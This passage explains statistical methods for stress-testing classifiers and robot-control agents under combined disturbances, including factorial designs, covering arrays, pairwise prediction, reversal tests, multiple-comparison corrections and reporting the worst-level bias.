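| Gap | 2 | 30 | 2 |

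In a *factorial design*, a tester runs every combination of the factors' levels instead of changing one factor at a time. Testing a system and its compressed version in thin and thick fog takes four runs, called the corners of the design. Going from thin to thick fog lowers each version's score by 65 points, and compression lowers the score by 2 points in either fog, so the corners show no interaction. In medium fog, which this design leaves out, compression lowers the score by 30 points.

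Testing a stressor at only two levels can't reveal a failure that appears only between them, because any number of curves pass through the same two points. *Response surface designs*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that two-level designs assume a straight-line response. Describing a curve with one bend takes at least three levels per stressor, and an S-shaped curve takes at least four.

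### Why a check at the centre can miss the gap

Engineers often look for curvature by adding *centre points*, which are runs in the middle of the range. According to the statistics company Minitab, curvature that involves the centre makes the average result there higher or lower than the average at the corners. For the harbour, the centre average is (80 + 50) / 2 = 65 and the corner average is (95 + 93 + 30 + 28) / 4 = 61.5, a difference of only 3.5 points.

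The centre-point difference is small because the two curves bend in opposite directions. In medium fog, the original scores 17.5 points above the 62.5% it would score if accuracy fell in a straight line, while the compressed version scores 10.5 points below its straight-line score of 60.5%. The centre-point check averages the bends, (17.5 − 10.5) / 2 = 3.5 points. The gap between the versions depends on the difference between the bends, 17.5 − (−10.5) = 28 points.

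With 200 separate pictures for each of the six results, the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the testers would probably attribute it to chance. The 28-point difference has a standard error of 5.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The testers can therefore find the problem in the same data if they compare the versions at each fog level instead of averaging across the levels.

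The same can happen with two numerical factors, such as fog and darkness. According to NIST, centre points detect curvature effectively but can't show which factor causes it, because the design combines the factors' curvatures. If these have opposite signs, they can cancel, and the check detects no curvature.

The usual check also needs an estimate of random error. Documentation for an add-in to the statistics program JMP describes a test that gets this estimate from repeated runs at the centre. That works for a chemical process, whose yield varies from run to run. But a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answers for the same pictures, so the estimate from repeated runs would be zero. Testers would have to use new pictures for each repeat or calculate the error from the number of pictures.

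### Fewer runs than a full factorial design

A full factorial design with m levels for each of k stressors needs mᵏ runs. With three levels, that is 9 runs for two stressors, 81 for four and 729 for six.

*Response surface designs* need fewer runs because they assume a simple shape. They fit a quadratic model, which allows each factor one bend and each pair of factors one interaction. For six factors, this model has only 28 unknown numbers, so 729 runs are far more than it needs. NIST's *Process Improvement* compares two common designs for three factors:

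- A *central composite design* has the 8 corners, 6 "star points" that set one factor to an extreme and the others to the middle, and 6 repeats of the centre, or 20 runs in total.
- A *Box-Behnken design* has 12 runs that set two factors to extremes and the third to the middle, plus 3 repeats of the centre, or 15 runs in total.

Without the repeats, these designs take 15 and 13 runs, compared with 27 for the full factorial.

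Neither the central composite design nor the Box-Behnken design fits stress testing perfectly. In the original central composite design, the star points lie outside the range of the corners. For a factor that runs from 10 to 20, they are at 6.6 and 23.4. If the lowest setting is no noise at all, testers cannot go below it, so they need the version that keeps the star points within the range. A Box-Behnken design never runs the corners, so it omits both conditions that an endpoint test would cover, the clean one and the one in which every stressor is severe.

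The quadratic model itself is a bigger problem. A classifier's accuracy often stays near its ceiling, drops steeply and then stays near its floor. A quadratic curve can't follow that shape, although NIST considers the model almost always sufficient for industrial processes. These designs therefore suit a narrow range around a known drop better than a range from clean pictures to unrecognisable ones.

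A *covering array* keeps all the levels but omits most of the combinations. In its simplest form, it includes every pair of settings from different stressors in at least one run. Suppose blur, darkness and noise each have levels 0, 1 and 2. Nine runs are enough if the tester tries every combination of blur and darkness and sets the noise to the remainder after dividing their sum by 3. For example, blur 1 and darkness 2 go with noise 0.

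Covering arrays come from software testing and rely on most failures being caused by only one or two factors. The nine runs contain a third of the 27 possible combinations, so they will probably miss a failure that needs one particular combination of all three stressors. Covering arrays are also better for finding failures than for explaining them. If accuracy is low in the run with blur 1, darkness 2 and noise 0, that run alone can't show which stressor or pair is responsible.

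### Predicting three stressors from pairs

Another way to save runs is to measure the simpler combinations and predict the rest. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) do this for classifiers in *TESTIFAI*. With three stressors at six levels each, including zero, there are 216 combinations, of which 1 is clean, 15 have one stressor, 75 have two and 125 have all three. Their program, TestifAI, runs the 91 with at most two stressors. It then trains a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the classifier's accuracy for any combination. With four stressors, it would run 171 of 1,296 combinations.

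If the stressors acted independently, the tester could predict accuracy under all of them by multiplying the accuracies under each one. Arif and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 90, 80 and 70% under three separate stressors, so the prediction for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. But this rule counts errors on clean inputs more than once. One model they tested scored 82.2% on undamaged driving scenes, so even if three stressors had no effect on it, the rule would predict 0.822³ = 55.5%. The tester can avoid this by dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy, multiplying the results together, and then multiplying the product by the clean accuracy. The random forest also avoids it, because it learns from the measured pairs.

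The TestifAI paper tested its method on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. It reports an error below 7% in predicting average accuracy over groups of stressor combinations, with 60 to 80% fewer model runs. The error rose to as much as 10.9 points where all three stressors were at level 3 or higher, and TestifAI had measured none of these combinations. A random forest also can't predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data, and three severe stressors may well lower accuracy more than any two.

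Errors for single combinations matter more in a search for a failure in the middle of the range, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in an average. More than 90% of these errors were within 10 points, but that figure includes the 91 combinations that TestifAI had measured. If all the larger errors were among the 125 predicted combinations, up to one in six of those predictions could be off by more than 10 points. The researchers also used some real three-stressor results to choose the forest's settings, and a user who skips those runs wouldn't have them.

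The method assumes that pairs of stressors reveal most interactions. Suppose a classifier can recognise a road sign by its colour, shape or symbol. Fog removes the colour, snow hides the shape and blur destroys the symbol. Any two of these leave one clue, so accuracy stays high in every paired test but collapses when all three occur together. Arif and colleagues acknowledged this limit and found that adding a modest number of tests with three stressors improved the predictions.

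TestifAI is better suited to interactions between two stressors at moderate levels, because it measures every level of every pair directly.

Combining stressors also makes it harder to tell how much an input has deteriorated, and the sum of their severity levels is a poor measure of it. Arif and colleagues compared two damaged versions of one picture, each with severity levels that added up to 10. Using a measure of image realism, they judged that the version with four stressors was probably still valid and the version with three probably was not.

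### Specifying a combined disturbance

Other researchers can repeat a combined test only if they know exactly what it involved. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a precise format for describing disturbances in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to control something such as a simulated robot. The format has seven entries for each disturbance, and the table shows them for a push on a simulated one-legged robot.

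| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The robot's physical environment |
| Factor | Push on the torso |
| Mode | Varies over time |
| Magnitude | 119 newtons |
| Resampling rule | New start time in each episode, new direction for each push |
| Schedule (optional) | Every 625 steps, for 10 steps |
| Seed | A number that fixes the random draws |

A combined disturbance is an ordered list of these specifications. The order matters. For example, noise added to a motor command may have no effect if the program then caps the command at the motor's limit.

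Each disturbance also has its own stream of random numbers. If all the disturbances shared one stream, removing the pushes to measure their contribution could also change the random noise in the motors, and the tester would be comparing two runs that differed in two ways.

Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances in two tasks, based on settings from earlier robotics projects. The two algorithms they tested got less than half their normal scores and did worse than under any single source of disturbance. This alone isn't evidence that the disturbances interact. If two disturbances each halve a score, a quarter of it should remain when both occur, even if neither changes the other's relative effect. Each combination was also tested at only one overall strength, so the results don't show how quickly the scores would fall under milder versions.

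Exact settings also let readers check the order of the levels. For a simulated robot arm, the four levels multiply the strength of the motors by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2. Doubling the strength is the largest change from normal if measured by subtraction, but the smallest if measured as a ratio. If an algorithm did worst at the third level, the cause might be this choice of order.

### Comparing levels on the same items

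Running every level on the same pictures allows a paired comparison, which usually has a smaller standard error, as explained earlier. Testers can pair an interaction in the same way. For each picture, they record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then calculate

X = (original − compressed in medium fog) − (original − compressed in thin fog).

In the harbour example, the average of X is 30 − 2 = 28 points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of X divided by the square root of the number of pictures.

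Pictures are the right unit of analysis for a question about one trained network, but a comparison of training methods must also account for differences between networks trained by the same method. Chen and colleagues therefore trained each method five times in their main experiments and tested each trained network on 20 episodes per condition. To calculate intervals, they resampled the five training runs 10,000 times, using the same selection for every condition in a task. Treating the 100 episodes per condition as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow, because each group of 20 comes from the same training run.

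### Testing whether a curve reverses

Suppose a classifier's error rates at five stress levels are 5, 12, 30, 22 and 26%, with 500 separate pictures at each level. A tester can compare two fits to these results. The free fit is the five measured rates, and the monotone fit is the closest curve that never falls. The monotone fit replaces the two rates that are out of order, 30 and 22%, with their average, giving 5, 12, 26, 26 and 26%.

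To check whether the free fit is better than the monotone fit by more than chance, the tester can simulate many data sets from the monotone fit. Only about 0.7% of them would depart from a monotone curve as much as the real data do. This is good evidence that the error rate falls at some point.

The failure rate is 4 points higher at the third stress level than at the severe end, but that difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. The severe end could still be the true worst level, so the result doesn't establish that an endpoint test would miss the worst level.

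Researchers often look for a reversal by fitting a quadratic curve and checking whether it turns. The statistics blog Data Colada warns that this can go wrong every time under realistic conditions, for example by finding a U shape in a logarithmic curve, which never turns. The same thing happens when errors level off, because a quadratic curve can't level off without then turning back. If the error rates are 5, 40, 65, 70, 72 and 73%, the best-fitting quadratic curve rises to about 76% and then falls to 70% at the last level, although the actual rates rise at every step.

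*Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) proposes fitting two straight lines instead, one to the low levels and one to the high levels. The test detects a reversal only if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are statistically significant. The software package *twolines* chooses where to divide the levels by fitting a smooth curve, finding its most extreme point inside the range, and adjusting from there. When errors level off as in the example, both lines rise, so the test detects no reversal.

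Comparing the monotone and free fits can lead to a different conclusion from the two-lines test. In the example with rates of 5, 12, 30, 22 and 26%, a line fitted to the last three levels falls by 2 percentage points per level, with a standard error of 1.4. The two-lines test therefore finds no significant reversal, although the monotone fit was clearly worse than the free one. Comparing fits is better for detecting any dip, and the two-lines test is better for testing whether errors keep declining once stress passes a certain level. Neither can detect a peak between two tested levels.

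### Correcting for many curves

A tester who examines enough curves will find reversals by chance. VLM-RobustBench has 378 curves for each set of questions. If none truly reversed, testing each at the 5% level could still produce about 19 false reversals.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. With 378 curves, each would need a p-value below about 0.00013. This keeps the chance of even one false reversal below 5%, but it misses many real ones.

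The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings to 5%, at least when the tests are independent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The tester accepts every result up to the last one that is below its limit. Suppose six curves have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040, 0.20 and 0.60. The first three limits are 0.008, 0.017 and 0.025, so the tester accepts the first three curves. The other three p-values are above their limits of 0.033, 0.042 and 0.05. Bonferroni's correction would accept only the first curve.

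When correcting for multiple comparisons, the tester has to count every curve examined, including the ones that looked uninteresting. Picking the six most striking curves from 378 and then correcting for only six would leave the false-positive rate too high.

### Why the worst level looks worse than it is

Even if a tester examines only one curve, the highest measured error rate tends to exceed the true rate at that level. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 20% at all five levels, and the tester uses a separate set of 400 pictures at each level. The standard error of each result is 2 percentage points. Some results will be above 20% and others below it by chance, and the tester will report the highest as the worst level. On average, the highest of five results is 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the tester would report about 22.3%.

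With two levels, the bias is easy to derive. The higher of two results is their average plus half the distance between them. The difference between two results has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, and the average size of a normally distributed difference is 0.80 times its standard deviation. The bias is therefore half of √2 × 0.80, or 0.56 standard errors. It grows with the number of results compared:

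| Number of equal levels or conditions | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the highest, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.4 |

The last column matches the number of conditions in ImageNet-C. In the example with five equal levels, the highest result would also fall on one of the three inner levels 60% of the time, so a flat curve would usually appear to have an interior peak.

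The bias is smaller when every level uses the same pictures, because an unusually difficult set raises all the results. If the results at every pair of levels have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The bias also nearly disappears when one level is truly much worse than the others, because luck then has little effect on which level has the highest result.

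A tester can remove the bias by measuring the suspected worst level again on new pictures. Adding new noise to the old pictures isn't enough, because those pictures may happen to be unusually difficult at that level. With 1,000 labelled pictures, a tester could use half to find the worst level and the other half to compare it with both ends of the range. If the true difference from the worse end is 5 points and 15% of answers change between correct and wrong, about 460 new pictures give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

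This second test also makes it easier to correct for having examined many curves. If a tester selects five striking curves from 378 and tests them on new pictures, the correction only has to cover those five tests.

### What to report

The next table shows how a tester might report results for a classifier that sometimes gives no answer. Each level has 500 pictures, and all the numbers in the table are percentages.

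| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5 | 12 | 30 | 22 | 15 |
| 95% interval | 3–7 | 9–15 | 26–34 | 19–26 | 12–18 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 38 |
| Wrong or no answer | 5 | 12 | 32 | 34 | 53 |
| Wrong among answers given | 5 | 12 | 31 | 25 | 24 |

Wrong answers peak at level 2, but wrong and missing answers combined are most common at the severe end. The classifier gives fewer wrong answers under severe stress partly because it gives fewer answers. An average over the five levels would hide this pattern, as would a table that omitted the missing answers.

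The tester should also report the worst level for each kind of failure, along with the error rate at that level on new pictures. If a second set of 500 pictures gave 27% wrong answers at level 2, with an interval of 23 to 31%, then 27% would be a better number to plan with than the original 30%.

Other researchers need the exact settings and random seeds for each level, the number of curves the tester examined and the weights used in any average. Ideally, the tester would also publish the system's answer to every item at every level, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error of any step in the curve.
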